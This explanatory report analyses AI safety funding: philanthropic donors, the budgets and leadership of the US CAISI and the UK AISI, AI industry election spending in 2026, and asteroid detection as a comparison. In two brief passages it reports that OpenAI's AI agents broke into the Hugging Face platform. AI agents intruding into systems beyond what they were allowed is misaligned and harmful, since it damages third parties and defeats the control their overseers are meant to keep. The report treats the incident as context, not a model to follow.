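Coefficient Giving accounted for nearly three-quarters of the private money in 2025 and for more than half of what funders expected to give in 2026. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A donor this large solves Olson's problem, but when one organisation makes most of the funding decisions, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was still catching up in 2025. It also says that conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and that many of the organisations it supports want most of their money to come from elsewhere.

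The field has lost a major donor before. Much AI safety funding has come from the effective altruism movement. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's leading backers, lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022 and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

The new donors are more numerous, but many owe their wealth to the same few companies. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported in November 2026 that the AI developer Anthropic had gone public at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its stock into a public benefit fund. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and donors influenced by effective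 altruism also support global health and animal welfare. In Spear's *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, one philanthropy adviser said he had yet to see hard evidence of billions being committed.

Such donors may have a financial interest in what the research finds. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, although a spokesperson has said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president. These ties don't show that anyone influenced Redwood's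 findings, but they do mean that an organisation that investigates AI companies may depend on people close to one of them for its next grant, and it could become more cautious without anyone asking it to.

Some evidence counters the fear that AI investors will fund only research that suits the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supports limits on the speed of AI development, stricter liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of AI companies. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money invested in AI.

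Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, asks what would happen if the leading AI developers lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. Donors with AI shares would all become poorer at the same time, so relying on a dozen of them is less safe than it seems. One of the people he consulted suggested that this might not matter, because funding would be much less useful after such a crash. That would be true if AI had stopped advancing. But if investors had merely overestimated profits, the most capable models would still be in use, and some of the people studying their dangers would have lost their jobs.

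## The US and British government centres that test AI models

The US government's centre for testing AI models has received about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, or roughly three cents per American. Its British counterpart receives six to eight times as much. The president's science adviser, members of both parties in Congress and OpenAI have all called for the American centre to get more money, but it had not received more by early December 2026. That year it also lost two directors and stopped publishing its results, though a larger budget probably would not have prevented either.

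Private donors cannot easily replace a government testing centre. They can pay independent testers, but a government centre can use secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, and developers may show it unreleased models they would not show to a charity.

### An office without a law of its own

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security, Chinese models and the success of American companies. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Testing has been voluntary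 under both names. Developers choose whether to sign an agreement with CAISI and don't have to act on its findings.

Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre, although a House committee approved a bill to do so in June 2026. Its funding therefore depends on a line or two in the documents that accompany each year's budget. It received the same amount in each of its first three budgets, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

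| Fiscal year | Money for CAISI | How Congress provided it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | A full-year act |
| 2025 | $10 million | A stopgap law that lasted all year |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | A full-year act, signed almost four months late |
| 2027 | $28 million requested, 2026 level so far | A stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026 |

### How Congress makes an appropriation

The US fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. An agency plans its request more than a year before the fiscal year begins, and its department and the White House budget office revise it. The president then sends a budget to Congress, which can ignore it. The House and the Senate each have an appropriations committee that divides federal spending into 12 bills. NIST is funded by the bill for commerce, justice and science,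 so it competes with the FBI, federal prisons, the weather service and NASA for shares of one total. That total was $82.6 billion in fiscal 2026 (James 2026, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*).

Both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it. If they miss the October deadline, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually funds agencies at the previous year's level. If it doesn't pass one in time, much of the government shuts down.

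President Trump proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million for fiscal 2026, but MeriTalk reported that a House panel proposed an increase instead. The panel approved its bill in July 2025, but the House and Senate did not agree on a common text until January 2026, after the longest government shutdown on record. The House then passed the bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on 23 January.

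The act gives NIST a large sum for research without setting a budget for CAISI, and an explanatory statement from the appropriations committees divides that sum up. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as requiring NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and directing "up to" $10 million of NIST's money to expanding that work through CAISI. NIST could therefore comply with both instructions by spending $55 million on AI and giving CAISI only $2 million of it.

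Congress wrote in the act that the statement should guide how agencies allocate the money. Agencies generally follow such statements, partly because they must ask the same committees for money again the next year. This statement also requires them to get approval before cutting a listed activity, but that protection does little for an activity with no minimum funding. Local projects, which are grants to named recipients in members' districts, are much safer. For police technology and NASA, for example, the text of the act in the Congressional Record (2026) fixes the sums for local projects and forbids transferring them to another purpose.

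The ceiling did no obvious harm in 2026. NIST's own figure for CAISI that year is $11 million, slightly above the sum in the statement, so NIST evidently did not withhold money from the centre. The wording would matter more if NIST's director or the White House disliked the centre.

### A larger CAISI in a smaller NIST

In April 2026 the president asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget and to cut funding for most of the rest of NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by the NIST officials Gates and Szakal, gives the figures below in millions of dollars. CAISI's money comes from the laboratory programmes line.

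| | 2025 | 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House committee's bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Help for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Local projects | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| Total without local projects | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

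Under the request, CAISI's budget would grow from $11 million to $28 million, while funding for the rest of NIST, excluding local projects, would fall by nearly 30 per cent. More than half of the cut would come from closing a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million.

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that July, puts CAISI's proposed budget at $27 million. This differs from the figure given by NIST's officials, probably because they counted about $950,000 of general adjustments that the committee did not. About $11 million of the increase would pay for tests of American and foreign models. Another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations, and is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".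 The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST. That is about $470,000 a post, so much of the money must be for computing and other costs.

The administration wanted CAISI to grow. But it put the increase in a budget that Congress was likely to reject, because the budget also contained cuts similar to ones Congress had refused a few months earlier. Legislators who wanted to save the manufacturing programme had to write their own bill, which would include CAISI's increase only if they chose to add it.

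The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). It kept the manufacturing programme but gave the laboratories slightly less than the president had requested and $119 million less than in 2026. Under that bill, any increase for CAISI would have to come from funding for other scientists at NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and recommends $81.1 billion for the whole bill, compared with the $75.2 billion the president requested. The larger total leaves more room for an increase at CAISI but does not guarantee one.

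### Ten million dollars and 663 million

NIST's fiscal 2026 budget included about 66 times as much money for local projects as for CAISI. The Congressional Record (2026) lists each project's recipient, location and amount, and the members of Congress who requested it. The University of South Florida received $2 million for a brain and biomedical research centre at the request of a Florida congressman. Portland State University received $2 million for semiconductor equipment at the request of a congresswoman and both of Oregon's senators. Other grants paid for buildings, including a biomedical centre at Hood College in Maryland.

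Olson's theory would explain this. A university knows exactly what it will gain from a $2 million grant and whom to thank. A member of Congress who won the same amount for CAISI would provide each American with about half a cent's worth of testing, and hardly any of his voters would hear about it.

The projects also make NIST look better funded than it is. Its total rose by $690 million between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, and local projects accounted for $663 million of that. Money for its laboratories fell by $13 million, which is more than CAISI's whole budget. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories asked House appropriators in a letter for more money for NIST and CAISI (ARI 2026). They said Congress should maintain or increase the $1.85 billion total. Because that total includes local projects, Congress could have given NIST more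 money, as they asked, by paying for more university buildings and without increasing funding for its laboratories.

None of this proves that local projects took money from CAISI. NIST's budget had no local projects in fiscal 2025, and CAISI still received $10 million. This is a weak test, because that year's stopgap law mostly repeated earlier figures, but it shows that money saved on local projects does not automatically go to testing. Some of the projects also produce public goods, such as published research on the brain. They may also help CAISI indirectly, because members of Congress got no projects under the 2025 stopgap and so had a reason to pass a full bill for 2026. That bill also protected NIST from most of the president's cuts.

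The House bill for fiscal 2027 is better evidence that local projects compete with the laboratories for money. It provides $725.4 million for laboratories and $274.6 million for local projects, which is exactly $1 billion in total. The committee may well have chosen a round number for the research account and then divided it, in which case any money for local projects reduced the amount left for laboratories. Even then, nobody can say how much of the local project money CAISI would otherwise have received.

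The comparison is most useful for showing what Congress could afford. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman sponsoring the bill to make CAISI permanent, thinks it will need close to $100 million a year. That is about $90 million more than it gets now, and the increase would equal about a seventh of what Congress set aside for local projects in the budget of CAISI's parent agency.

### The December deadline

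Fiscal 2027 began without a budget, under a stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September and that lasts until 11 December. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that, as of 30 November, the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that Congress still had to agree on what would follow the stopgap as of 3 December.

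Another stopgap looked likely. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported that the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee wanted to finish as many full-year bills as possible. His Democratic counterpart preferred to pass the uncontroversial ones and extend the rest into early 2027. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee wanted to extend all of them so that her party could negotiate after it took control of both chambers in January. The main dispute was over money for the war in Iran and did not involve AI.

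The White House also sent Congress a list of programmes it wants funded above last year's level under a new stopgap. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describe requests including missile defence, firefighting and the Artemis moon programme, but none for CAISI. If Congress extends current funding to February or March, CAISI will spend about half the fiscal year on its old budget. It would then have to hire specialists and buy computing time in the rest of the year, while preparing for the next deadline.

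Continuing resolutions give the budget the same bias towards existing policy that Baumgartner and his co-authors found. They protected CAISI from the cuts the president wanted for NIST, but also held back the increase he wanted for CAISI.

### Directors, publication and the White House

Besides its funding problems, CAISI lacked stable leadership in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then also became CAISI's acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

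In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, two months after asking Congress for $5 million for research and publication of that kind. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

CAISI continued to test models, but it had little effect on the government's decisions about them. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall had been briefed on Mythos and Fable, and his staff appear to have run tests a few days before the models went offline. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers,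 cabinet members and business leaders.

By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns was removed.

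In November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials who said the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics feared that political staff would alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. A White House official had told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

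Both the hope and the fear are reasonable, because no law protects the centre from change in either direction. The administration changed the centre's director, name and publication policy in one year without asking Congress. A $100 million budget would have paid for more tests, but officials could still have kept the results secret, which would have made the tests much less useful to the public.

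### Why support did not produce money

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, although Stigler's theory suggests that AI companies would oppose a body that can delay or embarrass them. The business software company Workday and two industry associations also signed ARI's letter, alongside safety groups and universities.

The companies' support for a larger CAISI budget is only weak evidence against the theory, because CAISI cannot delay a release. It gives developers expert tests at the taxpayer's expense, and they may hope that a respected voluntary tester will make compulsory rules seem unnecessary. In Wilson's terms, the costs are diffuse and some of the benefits are concentrated on the companies it tests. A better test of the theory would be whether the same companies still wanted a larger budget for CAISI if it could block a release.

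Kratsios's support is also compatible with public choice theory. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials generally want larger budgets for whatever they manage. In July Kratsios told the House Science Committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because people who can test advanced models earn much more in private companies. This is a good argument, but if The Information's report is correct, he was already helping to run the centre when he made it.

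It is harder to explain why a cause with so many supporters and no prominent opponent made so little progress. One reason is that supporting it required very little of most of them. A company can sign a letter, and an official can praise the centre at a hearing, without giving up anything else they want. Obernolte went further and proposed raising the $20 million a year in his bill to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Even if the amendment had passed, it would only have authorised the money, and appropriators would still have had to provide it.

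The budget figures therefore fit public choice theory's simplest explanation, that nobody wanted the increase enough to give up something else for it. The events of 2026 fit the theory less well. There is no public evidence that a company arranged Burns's dismissal or the end of publication. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic seems to have mattered more in the dismissal, and a president's dislike of one company differs from an industry's capture of its regulator. Anthropic's rivals may have benefited, but that does not show that they asked for it.

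### The British institute

Britain began with more money. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In the institute's founding paper, the government promised to keep yearly funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. It also gave the institute priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and shifted its focus from matters such as bias to crime and national security.

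UK AISI has put its funding at £66 million a year, or between $80 million and $90 million at recent exchange rates. That agrees with the Associated Press, which reported that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer reports a smaller gap, with UK AISI receiving almost six times as much as CAISI and employing more than three times as many people. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so if the Associated Press's ratio is right, the UK spends a share of its national income on its centre about 60 times as large as the US does.

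The two centres have similar legal powers, and neither can make a developer hand over a model or change it. They have an agreement to share research and testing. But in the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the developers credited UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. This is an incomplete measure of the centres' work, since companies choose what to include and CAISI's own reports were no longer public. It does suggest that developers give UK AISI useful access, even though the British government cannot force them to.

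UK AISI's published work is also a public good in the strict sense. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free software package for testing models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used two years of tests to describe how quickly models were improving at tasks such as hacking and laboratory biology. Countries that spend nothing on testing can read the report too, so the United States is to some extent free riding on Britain.

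The difference comes partly from how the two countries set budgets. In Britain only ministers can propose public spending, and the House of Commons last refused one of their requests in 1919. The government also sets most departments' budgets for several years at a time. A prime minister who wants a testing institute can therefore fund it without winning over an appropriations committee or waiting for a stopgap funding law to expire. American presidents must bargain with Congress every year, and Trump could not quickly get even the $17 million increase he requested.

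British ministers also had more to gain from the institute and fewer companies to offend. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and he founded the institute as he hosted the first international summit on the subject. Most frontier developers are American, and even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has a Californian owner. If a test delays a product, much of the cost falls on foreign shareholders, while the British government learns about technology it does not control. Olson and Stigler would therefore expect less resistance. But a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effects of the industry's location, the budget system and Sunak's personal interest.

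UK AISI has no more legal independence than CAISI. It is part of a government department, and ministers could close it or stop its publications without a vote in Parliament. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. The institute's closeness to the prime minister has not stopped it from publishing and appears to have helped it influence other departments and regulators. But that closeness would also make it easy for a less sympathetic prime minister to take control of the institute.

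## AI companies' election and lobbying money, 2025 to 2026

Two networks of AI industry donors spent at least $117 million on the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than ten times CAISI's annual budget. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state AI laws, and Public First wanted stricter rules. Neither network's main demands included public funding for safety research or testing, and there is no public evidence that any AI company has lobbied against such funding. The election is still a useful test of Olson's and Stigler's theories because companies and investors cared enough about a policy to spend their own money on it.

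### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports Republicans through a super PAC called American Mission and Democrats through another called Think Big. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the main super PAC had raised $75.5 million by March 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million, and Brockman and his wife had given another $25 million between them. The speed with which these three households organised is consistent with Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

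Public First started a few months later as a response, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Its largest known donor is Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million from Anthropic. In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, which would bring its share to about two-fifths. Scripps News reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million, but that share looks too high.

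Anthropic also barred Public First from using either donation to influence the election of any candidate. Other donors therefore had to pay for the election advertising. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that one of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. The restriction may have made little practical difference, since Anthropic's money could cover other costs and free up other donations for elections.

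The table combines official filings, the groups' own claims and a post-election count by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One light federal rulebook that overrides state laws | Stricter safeguards, and no override unless Congress passes stronger ones |
| Money raised | About $81 million in filings; more than $140 million by its own account | More than $80 million by June, then $20 million more from Anthropic |
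| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's own figure is higher partly because it includes pledges and money given to affiliates. Filings also show less spending than the table does. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The larger totals probably include state races, issue campaigns and running costs. Meta focused on state politics and announced plans to put $65 million into two super PACs of its own.

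Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used effectively in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Leading the Future planned to advertise on subjects voters already cared about, even if its advertisements never mentioned AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The network's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement, while the network promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

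Advertising about issues such as immigration makes sense for donors with an unpopular cause, because it gives voters little reason to ask what the sponsors want from Congress. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

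### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight between the networks took place in June, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that works for the US immigration authorities. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work, and pointed out that one of the company's founders had donated to Leading the Future.

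Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 35 per cent to 39. The better-funded of the two AI networks therefore lost, but Lasher was the favourite and had nearly as much help. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts all the pro-safety groups' spending for Bores at $19 million and reports that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help Lasher. On those figures, about $19 million supported Bores and $18 million opposed him or supported Lasher.

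Leading the Future gained little on policy from its spending, because Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. The campaign also cost the network donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

The spending may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending serves as a warning to legislators of what will happen if they regulate AI without the industry's involvement. This kind of influence leaves little evidence, since its main result would be bills that nobody introduces. A legislator in another state might drop a bill after watching the attacks on Bores, even if those attacks changed no votes in Manhattan.

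### South Carolina and the trouble with success rates

In November, Leading the Future's preferred candidate lost the contested race on which the group had spent the most. It and a new affiliate, Building the Future, spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to help the Republican senator Darline Graham keep her seat in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

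The AI money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews something to attack. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the network increased its spending in the final weeks as the seat came to look unsafe. Graham's weakness therefore attracted some of the money, and she might have lost by more without it. She was also running in a terrible year for Republicans. The Straits Times' *US midterms* explains that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran.

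In safe seats, by contrast, donors often back candidates who hardly need the help. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money there. Its candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but both records could have occurred even if the money had no effect. If each network had backed 14 candidates with an even chance of winning, and Leading the Future had also backed 34 certain winners and Public First three, they would on average have won 41 and 10 races respectively.

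Fairshake's results show how much a super PAC's success rate can depend on its choice of races. Fairshake's spokesman advertised an overall rate of about 92 per cent, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Among the competitive races called by the morning after the election, candidates backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine out of 12, according to White's earlier article, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). That count is no better a measure of the money's effect, because most of the nine losers were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere.

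The effect of AI money cannot be estimated from the 2026 elections, because they did not include similar races in which some candidates received it and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their chances of winning. Donors also may not get what they want when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

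### What the lobbyists asked for

Companies also lobby Congress directly, and US law requires them to report their spending. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a total of about $50.9 million on lobbying, apparently in 2025, according to Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, which cites figures from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles these reports. By comparison, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups for the midterms by September 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

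Total lobbying spending is a poor measure of AI lobbying. Companies report one sum for each quarter and a list of subjects, but not how much they spent on each subject or which side they took. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024, but it also lobbies on privacy, competition law and child safety. OpenAI, which has fewer other interests in Washington, reported $1.76 million that year, up from $260,000 in 2023.

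An AI company could therefore have asked an appropriator to keep CAISI's budget at $10 million, and these reports would not show it. OpenAI's public support for the centre gives little reason to suspect that one did. Developers have much more to lose from laws that can fine them or delay a product, and most of those laws have come from the states.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters chose a budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. After a compromise collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the clause, despite strong industry support for it and Republican control of Congress. The opposition was weaker than that margin implies, since Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the clause in the Senate,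 also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an order cannot repeal them. The White House proposed national legislation in March 2026, and Common Dreams reports that Build American AI urged Congress to adopt it. Congress had still not overridden the state laws by the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Democratic plan to override only state laws that are weaker than a new federal law.

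Leading the Future's case for a single national rule has some force. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so one large state can in effect set the rules for people who cannot vote there. A start-up may also struggle to pay for legal advice on 50 different laws, while a company like Google can easily afford it. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, says that a national framework would protect consumers, create jobs and help the United States compete with China.

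However, this is an argument for having one rule, not for making that rule weak. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so overriding state laws before it does would leave the largest developers with fewer duties than they have now. The problem for start-ups is also smaller than it sounds, because New York's law applies only to large developers of the most capable models.

The Senate's rules make it hard for either side to pass legislation. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes, as Hunt has reminded advocates of regulation, and Democrats will have 56 seats in January 2027. Forty-one senators can block either a new safety law or an ordinary bill to override state laws. Leading the Future can therefore lose many contested elections and still prevent federal regulation, but it will struggle to override the state laws that prompted its campaign.

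### Conviction or commercial advantage?

Anthropic's election spending fits poorly with a theory that sets a single industry against the public. The company funded a large part of the campaign for stricter rules, even though those rules would apply to its own models. In Olson's terms, it acted like a large member of a group who pays for a public good that the other members enjoy for free.

Anthropic says its spending is motivated by conviction. When it announced its first donation, Anthropic (2026) said that effective governance would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and denied that it wanted to hold back smaller developers. Its founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, years before there was demand for AI regulation. In July 2026 the company proposed that governments have a way to slow or block the release of dangerous models. As a leading developer,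 it would be among the first companies affected.

But a company can believe in a rule that is also good for its business. White says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the feud "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic sells its models partly on their reputation for safety, and rules that match its existing practices might cost it less than its rivals. Anthropic would then resemble Yandle's bootleggers as well as his Baptists. Public First also supports limits on AI chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

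Anthropic's support for the proposal to let governments block a model is the best evidence that it acts from conviction, because the measure could cost it a great deal. The evidence would be stronger if the proposal were close to becoming law, since a company risks little by supporting a measure it does not expect to pass. The commercial explanation depends on Anthropic having lower compliance costs than OpenAI and Google, which no public figures establish. Both motives are probably present, but the public record cannot show how much each matters.

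Anthropic's priorities matter more than its motives to anyone trying to fund a public good. The four aims it listed for Public First in February were transparency from developers, a strong federal framework, export controls, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Funding for research or testing was not among them.

### Voters who paid attention

Many voters had strong opinions about AI policy in 2026, although Downs's theory of rational ignorance predicts that they would pay it little attention. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that in an autumn CNBC poll, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause development of advanced AI until Congress had passed rules, while 32 per cent did not. In NBC's election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 56 per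 cent said that AI and data centres had been crucial or a major factor in their choice of candidate, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

By contrast, in a June survey of more than 6,000 people cited by Rogelberg, AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Public concern probably grew over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The wording of the questions also matters, because people in the survey had to rank AI against issues like prices and health care, while those in the exit poll could call AI a major factor without choosing it over other issues.

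The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers used to train and run models. In Wilson's terms, data centres impose a concentrated cost on people who live nearby, who may face noise, construction and higher electricity bills. This gives them a strong reason to organise, just as truckers had when they feared competition. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

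The theory was therefore a poor guide to how much voters would care about AI, but a better guide to which issues they organise around. Safety testing, unlike a data centre, has no nearby residents to organise around it. A voter angry about a data centre at the end of her road may help elect a representative who restricts data centres, without either of them ever hearing of CAISI.

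## Asteroid detection, a public good with no organised opponent

In the 2000s NASA spent about $4 million a year looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. No company loses money when an astronomer finds an asteroid, and there is no sign that anyone lobbied against the search. It was therefore neglected rather than opposed. By 2019 NASA was spending $157 million a year on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them, largely because this work had become useful to people with other aims, such as choosing a destination for astronauts.

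The benefits of asteroid detection are spread very widely. Astronomers around the world send their observations to a centre that publishes them, so a country that has never paid for a telescope gets the same warning as the United States. The potential victims of an impact also can't organise beforehand, as the neighbours of a planned data centre can, because nobody can predict who they will be.

### Two goals for the search

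A NASA report in 1992 concluded that objects more than 1 kilometre wide were the greatest danger and that astronomers could find most of them within a decade. In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks that amateur astronomers could see. Within weeks the House science committee asked NASA to catalogue every object of that size that crosses the Earth's orbit within ten years. NASA set up an office for the work in 1998 and aimed to find 90 per cent of them in a decade. By 2014 it had found about 95 per cent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014).

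In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder goal of finding 90 per cent of the objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An object that size could devastate a region. NASA had found only about 45 per cent of them by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* puts the total at around 25,000, so nearly 14,000 had not been found.

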